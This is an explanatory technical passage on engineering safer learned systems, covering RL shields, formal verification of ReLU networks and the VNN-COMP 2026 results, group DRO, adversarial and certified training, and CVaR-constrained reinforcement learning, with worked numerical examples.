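Galesloot and colleagues compared shielded and unshielded learning on four benchmarks and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. In a Pac-Man task with about 118,000 states, the average of the worst 1% of shielded runs beat the average of all unshielded runs at every dataset size. Across the benchmarks, the shield helped most when data was scarce, and with enough data the two versions generally performed about equally well. However, this shield doesn't account for past risks, so it doesn't limit the risk over a whole mission.

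Brorholt and colleagues start with no data and recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes as the policy learns. They also assume that the possible moves are known. They tested the method on five simulated tasks, with 100 repetitions of each. In one task, the policy earned rewards for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well. The shield reduced the final policy's chance of an unsafe episode from 99.2% to about 4%, but it also reduced the average reward from 30 to 8. In an aircraft task, 8.3% of episodes were unsafe even with the shield, above its 5% limit. The other aircraft moved at random, so the model improved slowly, and the shield mostly fell back on the safest actions available.

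A shield that changes with the data can also block an unfamiliar action because the risk might be high, so the policy never collects the data that would show the action to be safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the policy take a random action 5% of the time, regardless of the shield. Without these random actions, the policy missed better routes in two of the five tasks. However, about five actions in a 100-step episode now bypass the shield, so it is no longer a hard boundary during training. That may be acceptable in a simulator but would be hard to justify on a real aircraft.

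### Large, hidden and wrong models

Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle models with billions of states, but the number of states grows quickly. Five drones on a grid of 100 cells have 10 billion possible arrangements. Engineers can divide the range of a continuous quantity, such as speed, into small intervals, but each added quantity multiplies the number of states.

The shield also depends on information about the current state. If flying east is safe from cell 2B but not from 3B, and the drone's sensors can't distinguish the two cells, the shield has to block it in both. Shields that work with incomplete information can be safe, but they may block many useful actions, and the best policy under partial observation can be impossible to compute.

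Some researchers relax these requirements by replacing part of the model with a learned estimate. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) accounts for sensor noise in its safety rules, but such shields typically look only one or a few steps ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) looks further ahead by training a model to estimate the probability that a whole manoeuvre will finish safely. In simulated navigation, this made training considerably safer without reducing performance. *ProSh* (2025) combines a risk budget with a learned estimate of risk, and its guarantee depends on that estimate's accuracy. These methods suit environments that nobody can model completely, but they reintroduce a learned component whose errors can cause harm.

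A conventional shield can fail just as badly if its model is wrong. It can keep a drone out of every cell marked as a building, but it can't help the drone's camera recognise a crane that is missing from the map. On the grid, the shield allows a drone in 3B to fly north because, in its model, the wind can push the drone no further than 4C. If a strong gust carries the drone two cells east instead, it hits the building at 5C. Wider confidence intervals would not prevent this crash, because the model doesn't include a two-cell push.

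## Proving what a neural network can and cannot output

A shield blocks bad actions without examining the neural network that proposes them. For some networks, engineers can also prove what the network itself will and won't output. Such a proof, known as formal verification, shows that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set. If $N$ is the network, $X$ the set of inputs and $S$ the set of acceptable outputs, the claim to prove is

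$$N(x)\in S\quad\text{for every }x\in X.$$

The set $X$ might contain every encounter in which another aircraft is close and straight ahead, or every image that differs only slightly from a given photograph. A proof covers all of these inputs, not just the ones tested. For example, a verifier could check that Luo and colleagues' networks predict lower energy use for one chiller than for two at every load in a stated low range.

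### Bounding a very small network

Many networks consist mainly of ReLU units. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. Consider a network with two of them:

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),$$

where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the property to prove is $y\ge-0.5$.

The method that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation, which works out the range of each quantity in turn. The sum $x_1+x_2$ lies between 0 and 2, and so does the first ReLU's output. The difference $x_1-x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, so the second ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1. The bounds on $y$ are therefore −1 and 2. A lower bound of −1 is too weak to prove the property, but it doesn't disprove it either, because no input gives −1. The method arrives at −1 by treating the two ReLU outputs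 as independent, but the first is 0 only if both inputs are 0, and then the second is 0 as well.

Linear relaxation preserves the connection by bounding each ReLU with straight lines. The first ReLU never receives a negative number, so it simply outputs $x_1+x_2$. (Researchers call such a unit stable.) The second may receive any $z$ from −1 to 1, and over that range its output never rises above the line $(z+1)/2$. Therefore

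$$y\ \ge\ (x_1+x_2)-\frac{x_1-x_2+1}{2}\ =\ \frac{x_1+3x_2-1}{2}\ \ge\ -0.5.$$

This only just proves the property. It could not prove $y\ge-0.4$, because at $z=0$ the line is 0.5 higher than the ReLU.

Splitting on the sign of $x_1-x_2$ makes the bound exact. If $x_1\le x_2$, the second ReLU outputs 0 and $y=x_1+x_2$. If $x_1\ge x_2$, it outputs $x_1-x_2$ and $y=2x_2$. Neither expression can be negative, so the true minimum is 0 and the property holds with a margin.

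A verifier can also split the inputs. If it cuts the square of possible inputs into four equal squares, plain interval arithmetic gives lower bounds of −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which is again just enough. Other verifiers use zonotopes, sets in which each quantity is a fixed centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) presents them as an efficient step beyond intervals. Because the unknowns are shared, a zonotope also preserves the connection between the two ReLUs, and here it gives a range from −0.5 to 2.

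Branch and bound repeats these steps on larger networks. The verifier bounds the output over the whole input set and stops if the bound proves the property. Otherwise it splits on a ReLU or an input, bounds each part, discards the parts where the property holds and splits the rest again.

If no parts remain, the verifier has proved the property. If it finds an input that breaks the property, it has a counterexample. For example, $x_1=x_2=0$ gives $y=0$, which disproves the claim $y\ge0.5$, and anyone can confirm this by running the network. If time runs out first, the property may be true or false. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete, meaning their proofs are correct but they leave some true properties unproved.

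### Why the cases multiply

Once the verifier has fixed which ReLUs are active, the network is a linear formula, and standard linear programming can find its minimum. But a network with $n$ ReLUs has up to $2^n$ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. For 300 ReLUs, that is about $2\times10^{90}$, too many to check one by one.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the problem is hard in general by showing that a network can encode logic puzzles. Let each variable be 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "$a$ or $b$ or $c$" becomes

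$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b-c),$$

which is 1 if at least one variable is true and 0 if none is. A final unit adds up the clauses, and the total equals the number of clauses only if every clause is true. (More ReLUs can force the inputs to be 0 or 1, since $x-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ is zero only at those two values.) An input that reaches the full total is therefore a solution to the puzzle.

This makes the search for a violating input NP-complete. A proposed input is easy to check, but a method that found a violating one quickly for every network would also solve every other problem in NP quickly, which would prove that P = NP.

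The result is about the worst case, and real networks are often easier to verify. In the experiments by Katz and colleagues, splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to determine all the others.

### Collision advice from 45 small networks

Those experiments used an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones on how to avoid other aircraft. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying size for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers replaced the table with 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

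Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice, and the system gives the one with the lowest score. The options are "clear of conflict", which means the drone can stay on course, and weak or strong turns to the left or right. There are 45 networks because the advice also depends on the previous advice and on how soon the aircraft will lose vertical separation.

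Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those could not rule out a bad output on an untested input. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties and tried to prove them. The table shows some of the results.

| Property | Result in 2017 | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | proved for 41 networks, timeout on 4 | 110 hours for the proofs |
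| If it is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | proved for 42 networks each | 11 hours |
| If it is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | timeout on 1 network | not reported |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | counterexample for 1 network | 11 hours |

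The counterexample in the last row confirmed a fault that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property poorly described what they wanted. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the other aircraft was distant and slow, and 35 networks violated it. The developers accepted this because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice.

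*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the same ten properties nine years later. The original checks took seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 checks, and three tools settled every one, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Graphics processors account for part of the gain and better bounds for much of the rest. The proofs cover only the network's advice, so they don't show that a drone following it will avoid a collision.

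### The 2026 competition

The competition tested thirteen tools on rented computers of equal cost. Each task consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a timeout earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150. The organisers grouped related tasks into benchmarks and rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100.

The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 tasks. The networks included simple controllers, image classifiers, small vision transformers and models that predict power flow through a grid. The smallest had about 100 parameters and the largest 138 million.

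| Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Tasks settled | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the tasks. It uses branch and bound with linear relaxation, adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten its bounds, and takes earlier splits into account when it computes later bounds. The score is a better guide to its ability than the 94%, because nearly a third of the tasks came from a single benchmark of very small sentence classifiers.

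Comparing SuperSimple with α,β-CROWN shows how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple searches for counterexamples and then tries linear relaxation, but never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 1,182, but it completed only 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN completed 1,982. Counterexamples were often easy to find, but most proofs needed more than one round of bounds.

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Its second place with no wrong answers is impressive for largely AI-written software. But people may not have read all of its code, which strengthens the case for checking a verifier's answers separately.

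The count of wrong answers includes missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate's developer blamed a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT made 86 of its 94 errors on the sentence classifiers, and nnenum made 54 of its 58 there. α,β-CROWN made its one error on a benchmark in which the designers had planted counterexamples that are hard to find. It settled 59 of the 60 tasks there but scored 440 points because of the penalty for that error, while Vibecheck settled only 53 and scored 530.

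### When the verifier is wrong

A false proof is more dangerous than a timeout because engineers may rely on it. The competition's organisers can miss false proofs because they usually don't know the right answer. They accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

On a benchmark of vision transformers, a tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 tasks, while α,β-CROWN managed 123. ACT may have a better method, but its score is weak evidence that its proofs are correct. The benchmark's designers had removed most tasks with counterexamples and warned that it might therefore not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

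Even a correct algorithm can give a wrong answer because computers round numbers. In double precision, $(10^{16}+1)-10^{16}$ gives 0, while $(10^{16}-10^{16})+1$ gives 1. Running a large network takes millions of additions, which different processors may perform in different orders. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error in their tool and corrected it when it grew too large, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. One remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers say it is sound in this respect when it runs on an ordinary processor.

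Rounding affects counterexamples too. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that some counterexamples in the 2025 competition broke a property on one computer but not on another. The organisers therefore scored the results twice, once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, they accepted more counterexamples from other tools. These contradicted more of the claims made by a tool called SobolBox, raising its count of wrong answers from 55 to 437. SobolBox estimates bounds by sampling, so its developer never described its claims as true proofs.

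A tolerance also changes the question, because a property can be true as written but false when loosened slightly. In 2026 the organisers ran every counterexample in one fixed software environment and required the input to satisfy the stated limits exactly. If the output fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still earned its points, but the organisers did not count the result against a tool that claimed a proof. This is a sensible compromise, although whether a counterexample very close to the limit is accepted still depends on how one particular program rounds.

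Running the network once cannot confirm a proof, so proofs need a different kind of check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes a verifier that also writes a certificate, which a much simpler program can check. The certificate is a tree of the case splits the verifier made. Each branch ends with a list of multipliers that combine the known inequalities into a contradiction.

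For the two-ReLU network, the tree has one split. Suppose some input gave $y<-0.5$. In the branch where $x_1\le x_2$, the multipliers are 1 and 1, and adding $x_1\ge0$ and $x_2\ge0$ gives $y\ge0$, a contradiction. In the branch where $x_1\ge x_2$, the multipliers are 0 and 2, and doubling $x_2\ge0$ again gives $y\ge0$. The checker only has to confirm that the branches cover every case and that the sums are right. If rounding errors led the verifier to produce an invalid proof, the check fails and warns the user.

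The checker must itself be reliable. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that the checker built into Marabou, a widely used verifier, also rounds its numbers. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a replacement that uses exact arithmetic and is written in a language that lets its developers prove it correct.

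The main obstacle is the size of the certificates, which can grow exponentially with the number of units, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) tries to make them smaller, but some true properties have no short certificate unless NP = coNP, which few computer scientists expect. The competition organisers hope to require certificates eventually, and anyone who uses a verifier for a safety-critical system has good reason to ask for them now.

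### What verifiers can handle

Small networks that act as safety certificates are among the most useful networks to verify. Vamsi and colleagues trained a network to compute a car's safety margin, but it scored some unsafe states as safe. If a network is small enough, a verifier can search every state for such errors.

One competition benchmark tests verifiers on control tasks with two to six state variables, using networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Each task asks the verifier to prove, over the whole bounded state space, that the certificate never marks an unsafe state as safe and that the controller never takes the machine out of the set marked safe. Three tools settled all 12 tasks, with six proofs and six counterexamples. The network under test includes a model of the machine's motion, so the proof depends on that model.

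An image classifier's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the classifier with 138 million parameters, partly because some of the properties let only a single pixel change. The vision transformers it had difficulty with had only about 70,000 parameters, but their designers had left out the easy tasks. Rewriting a network can also make it harder to verify, as a program called Relusplitter does by reducing the number of stable units while keeping the outputs the same. Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, though this usually reduces accuracy.

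Some of the most practical results were counterexamples. On three networks that recognise traffic signs, α,β-CROWN found slightly altered images that changed the network's answer in 36 of 45 tasks, and no tool proved any of these networks' properties.

Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain that standard methods need all their matrices to fit on one graphics processor. They adapt techniques for training large models to spread the work over several processors.

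Language is harder because there is no natural definition of a small change to a text. The competition's sentence classifiers decide, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which define a point. The designers rewrote each sentence in ways meant to preserve its meaning, and drew the smallest box containing all the resulting points. The verifier then tried to prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. It succeeded for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, and a counterexample may be a point that matches no real sentence.

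Checking a full language model on every possible text is infeasible. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of texts grows exponentially with their length, so a verifier that can only run the model may have to try them all. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about $10^{47}$ texts of just ten tokens. A feasible proof needs a set of texts whose structure the verifier can exploit.

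The first attempts on GPT-type models cover far smaller sets. *ZonoGPT* (2026), by Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen, works towards passing sets of inputs through large GPT models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, predicts the same next token when the numbers that represent a text change very slightly. The method multiplies its estimated error by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, sampling revealed some false guarantees. With a factor of 2, tests on 150 samples from GPT-2 and a smaller model found none, but the main success rate fell from 54% to 40%. These tests are useful but do not amount to a proof, because by the rule of three, finding no false guarantees in 150 samples is still compatible with an error rate of about 2%.

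### One image at a time

Most of the image benchmarks test local robustness. A network is locally robust at an image $x$ if it gives the same answer for every image $x'$ in which no pixel differs by more than $\delta$:

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\delta.$$

Such a proof does not apply to the next image. Suppose the two-ReLU network accepts an input when $y$ is above 1. At $x_1=x_2=0.9$, $y$ is 1.8, and it stays at 1.6 or more if each input changes by up to 0.1, so the network provably accepts every input in that range. At $x_1=x_2=0.51$, $y$ is 1.02, and lowering each input by only 0.02 reduces it to 0.98, so the network no longer accepts the input.

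Katz and colleagues saw the same pattern in one of the ACAS Xu networks. They tested five arbitrarily chosen inputs. At three, no change of up to 0.1 altered the network's advice, but at the other two a change of 0.05 was enough. An engineer who proves robustness on 1,000 test images therefore has 1,000 separate guarantees. The share of test images that pass is only a statistical estimate of how often the network will be robust on new images, and only if those resemble the test images.

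The changes covered are also tiny. The vision transformer tasks let each pixel vary by 1/255 of its range, and one robotics benchmark covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. A photograph of a stop sign in fog differs from a clear one by far more. Another benchmark covers larger changes by using a second network to generate slanted versions of a handwritten digit. Several tools settled all 72 of its tasks, proving the property in 64, but those proofs cover only the distortions the second network can produce.

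Global robustness limits how much a network's scores can change between any two similar inputs. To prove it, Katz and colleagues ran two copies of a network side by side, which doubled the number of ReLUs, and they succeeded only on small networks. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) develops zonotopes for this problem. However, no useful classifier can be locally robust everywhere. If its scores vary smoothly and it gives different answers to different images, its answer must change at some boundary, and a small change to an image close enough to that boundary can always change the answer.

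## Training for the worst case

A verifier may find that a network gives dangerous answers to some inputs, but engineers then have to train a better network. Ordinary training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss on the training data. Training for the worst case instead assumes an opponent who changes the data to make the network do as badly as possible, within limits that the designer sets. If $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\mathcal{Q}$ for the set of data distributions the opponent may choose from, training tries to solve

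$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[L(\theta)].$$

This is the minimax rule applied to whole distributions of cases. The training protects only against the changes that $\mathcal{Q}$ includes, so choosing that set is the designer's main decision.

### Two groups of cases

Suppose a driverless car uses a network to detect pedestrians, and 95% of the pedestrians in the training data are seen by day and 5% at night. Model A misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 40% at night. Model B misses 5% by day and 12% at night. A misses 3.9% overall (0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40%) and B misses 5.35%, so ordinary training favours A. But an opponent who could choose the time of day would send the car out at night, when A misses more than three times as many pedestrians as B.

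Distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO, is the general name for training against a set of distributions. Group DRO, the version for known groups, looks for the model whose worst group does best. Training only on whichever group is currently worst can be unstable, so the usual algorithm trains on all the groups but gives each group $g$ a weight $w_g$. After each step it raises the weights of groups with a high loss $L_g$ and rescales all the weights to add up to 1:

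$$w_g\ \leftarrow\ \frac{w_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_k w_k\,e^{\eta L_k}},$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed.

With the error rates as losses, $\eta = 1$ and a starting night weight of 5%, the night weight rises to 7.1% after one update and 10.1% after two while the model is A. If the night weight is $w$, A's weighted error is $2+38w$ per cent and B's is $5+7w$ per cent, so B has the lower weighted error once $w$ passes 9.7%. A real network changes gradually instead of jumping from A to B, but the growing weight pushes it in the same direction.

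*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) compares the two kinds of training on standard image tests. In one test, a network distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds, and most of the waterbirds it trains on appear against water. Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 97.3% but only 62.6% in the worst group. Group DRO gave 92.7% on average and 90.6% in the worst group. In another test, a network decides whether a person has blond hair, and blond men make up only about 1% of the data. Group DRO raised the worst group's accuracy from 47.7% to 89.3% and lowered the average from 94.9% to 92.6%, which is a very good trade for something like a pedestrian detector.

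### Groups that change, and groups nobody labelled

Group DRO assumes that each group will look the same in use as it did in training. Jo and colleagues tested this by training on blond men without glasses and testing on blond men with glasses, and Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% to 59.8%. The team's method, which also lets the opponent alter the network's internal representation of each image, with more freedom in groups that have few examples, reached 72.1%. That is still 18 points below its result without the shift. A different shift, from waterfowl to seabirds, lowered Group DRO's result by only about two points once the team corrected some wrong labels.

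Very small groups cause another problem, because a network can memorise them. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, mostly used sets of 800 training images with only 8 in each rare group. In one artificial task, an ordinary network correctly classified every training image but only 1.8% of new images from the worst group. Once the training loss is near zero in every group, reweighting has almost no effect, so Group DRO also needs measures against memorising, such as stopping training early.

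With such measures, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 50.3% on the artificial task, and from 42.1% to 75.6% on one set of tissue samples from two hospitals. In one smile-detection task, it slightly lowered worst-group accuracy. The team had only two images from each rare group to choose between versions of a model, so the measured accuracy on each of these groups could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

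These results depended on correct group labels, which engineers often don't have. Delzer and Bender tried finding the groups automatically, but the method produced usable labels for only five of nine datasets. On the same tissue samples, Group DRO with these labels reached 38.6% accuracy in the worst group, lower than the uncorrected network.

A simple way to work without labels is to train one network, treat the cases it gets wrong as the neglected group, and give those cases more weight when training a second network. In the comparison by Jo and colleagues, this method got 83.8% of the worst group right on the bird test and 81.5% on the hair test, much better than ordinary training but worse than Group DRO with correct labels.

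Training could also minimise the CVaR over individual cases, which needs no group labels. With a fraction of 5%, the CVaR is at least as high as the average loss of any group that makes up 5% or more of the data, so a low CVaR means a low average loss for every such group. But minimising CVaR can select the wrong model. If every missed pedestrian counts as a loss of 1, A's misses make up 3.9% of all cases, or 78% of the worst 5%, so its CVaR is 78%. B's misses make up all of the worst 5%, so its CVaR is 100%. Minimising CVaR therefore selects A, because CVaR doesn't measure how heavily A's misses concentrate at night.

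### Attacking the network during training

An opponent can also change each input separately. Adversarial training tries to solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} L(f_\theta(x'),y)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is an image with the correct label $y$, $x'$ is an altered version, $f_\theta$ is the network, and the radius $\epsilon$ is the most that any pixel may change.

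For each training image, the software calculates how the loss depends on every pixel and moves each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss. It pulls back any pixel that has moved further than $\epsilon$. After several rounds, it updates the network's weights using the altered image and the correct label. Each round needs another pass through the network, so training with ten rounds takes roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

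Researchers measure the result as robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a standard set of attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones. The most robust model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, had a robust accuracy of 75.28% when each pixel could change by up to 8/255 of its range. On unaltered images, it scored 93.6% and the best ordinary classifier scored 99.5%, so the robust model made about 13 times as many mistakes.

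Adversarially trained networks were on average 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, depending on the test. Bunzel points out that papers on adversarial training rarely report this comparison, which makes the loss of accuracy easy to miss.

The protection also covers only the kind of change chosen for training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier work in which altering only the hue and saturation of CIFAR-10 images cut a network's accuracy to below 10%. An adversarially trained network might do better, but training with a limit of 8/255 per pixel gives no assurance about larger colour changes.

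### Training on proven bounds

Adversarial training may underestimate the worst-case loss because an attack can miss the worst change to an input. Certified training instead minimises a proven upper limit on that loss, though the limit is usually too high. It normally comes from interval bound propagation. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), this technique is at the core of all recent leading methods.

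Take the earlier network with two ReLUs,

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),$$

and suppose it should accept an input by giving a $y$ above 1. Let both inputs be 0.65, and let each change by up to 0.1. The lowest possible $y$ is 1.1, which an attack finds easily by lowering both inputs to 0.55. The network therefore accepts every input in the range. But interval bounds prove only that $y\ge0.9$. Certified training counts this as a failure and changes the weights to raise the bound, even though no input in the range causes an error.

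Because this costs accuracy, two newer methods aim for an estimate between the attack and the proven limit. MTL-IBP mixes the two losses:

$$\alpha L_{\text{certified}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{adversarial}}.$$

SABR applies interval bounds to a smaller box around the input that the attack found. In the example, a box one tenth as wide, in the corner where both inputs are 0.55, gives a lower bound of 1.08. This bound is much closer to the true minimum, but it proves nothing about the rest of the range, so a verifier still has to check the finished network.

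### What certified accuracy measures

Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the network gives the right answer throughout the allowed range. Ladner and colleagues report it for six networks trained with MTL-IBP. The verifier α,β-CROWN checked 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Checks that timed out |
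|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 (4.99%) timed out. The network may be robust on those images too, so certified accuracy is a minimum. At 2/255, true robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the network of normal width and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide one. The wide network could therefore be more robust, despite its lower certified accuracy.

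At 8/255, the best certified accuracy in the table is less than half the robust accuracy of the best model in Bunzel's comparison. The figures come from different networks, so the gap doesn't measure how many successful attacks the testers missed. A designer who wants proofs at this radius has to accept a network that misclassifies more than 40% of unaltered images.

Published results in this field may also be too favourable. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) explain in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that researchers commonly tune their methods on the images they use for the final test. When the team repeated its CIFAR-10 experiments with separate images for tuning, every method gave a worse trade-off between standard and certified accuracy.

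Kaulen and colleagues also found that results at a radius of 8/255 have barely improved since the first methods based on interval bounds, but that newer methods are clearly better at smaller radii. With careful tuning, SABR beat earlier results at 2/255 by more than a percentage point in both standard and certified accuracy.

### How much to protect against

A larger radius makes the network more conservative, sometimes with no benefit. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90% even with larger models and more data, partly because some altered images also fool people, according to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. If an altered photograph of a dog no longer looks like a dog, training the network to keep the old label teaches it to misclassify the image.

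Group DRO can be too cautious in a similar way. Suppose half the night images are so dark that nobody could see the pedestrian. The night group will then have the highest loss whatever the network learns, and the algorithm will keep raising that group's weight, which lowers daytime accuracy. Minimax regret avoids this, but someone has to estimate the lowest loss any model could achieve in each group.

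Kaulen and colleagues recommend training many versions of a network and plotting standard accuracy against certified accuracy, so that users can see the trade-off and choose the balance they need. Combining networks may also reduce the loss of accuracy. Among the CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel compared at a perturbation limit of 8/255, a system that combines a robust network with an ordinary one came closest to the best ordinary classifier, trailing it by 4.3 points.

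### Limits on expected cost

When a policy makes a series of decisions, a single bad action may matter less than the total harm over a whole run. Constrained reinforcement learning gives each step a cost $c_t$ as well as a reward $r_t$, and looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le d.$$

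Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe a widely used method that trains on the penalised reward $r_t-\lambda c_t$ and adjusts the penalty weight $\lambda$ along the way:

$$\lambda\ \leftarrow\ \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(C-d)\big),$$

where $C$ is the policy's current expected cost and $\eta$ is a step size. If the limit is 1, the expected cost is 3 and $\eta$ is 0.1, then $\lambda$ rises by 0.2. Nobody has to find the right penalty weight by hand. But the weight rises only after the policy has exceeded the limit, so the method doesn't prevent violations during training.

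A limit on expected cost also allows rare disasters. Suppose a warehouse robot is allowed to cause an average of at most \$1 of damage per trip. Policy P scuffs a box on every trip, which costs \$1. Policy Q causes no damage on 999 trips out of 1,000, but knocks over a rack on the remaining trip, which costs \$1,000. Both policies exactly meet the limit, though Q could kill someone standing next to the rack.

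Kushwaha and colleagues contrast such limits with ones that must hold at every step, such as a minimum distance between vehicles. Engineers often enforce these stricter limits with a safety filter. A limit on CVaR is less strict than a limit at every step, but it still restricts rare disasters. Over the worst 1% of trips, P costs an average of \$1 and Q costs \$100, so a CVaR limit of \$10 would rule out Q.

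### Learning from the worst runs

The standard way to train a policy for CVaR is to run it many times, keep only the worst fraction of runs, and adjust the policy to improve them. Keeping the worst 5% discards 95% of the runs, as Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Return Capping*. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the general rule that, for a fraction $\alpha$, only about $\alpha N$ of $N$ runs contribute to the estimate. Getting 1,000 useful runs therefore takes 20,000 runs at 5% and a million at 0.1%.

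Sometimes the worst runs contain no useful information. In a test game used by Mead and colleagues, a gambler starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. Staking everything each time gives the highest average, about 268 tokens, but loses everything in 74% of games. If a system that bets this way trains on only its worst 20% of games, all of them end with nothing, so the method has no basis for preferring one choice to another and learning stops.

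One earlier remedy was to train for the average first and gradually shift the emphasis to the worst runs, but the policy can get stuck near the policy that is best on average. Mead and colleagues instead keep every run but count any result above a cap as equal to the cap. With a cap of 17 tokens, staking everything scores about 4.5 on average and betting nothing scores 16, so training favours betting nothing.

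They prove that the best policy under the right cap is also the best for CVaR. In this game, the right cap is the highest result among the best policy's worst 20% of games. Nobody knows this number beforehand, so the software estimates it from recent runs. The method consistently outperformed the alternatives in their tests.

The best action may also depend on what has already happened, as *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) explains. A warehouse robot that has already caused \$500 of damage may need to act differently from one in the same position that has caused none. Mead and colleagues therefore include the running total in the state. This gives the policy the information it needs but also more situations to learn.

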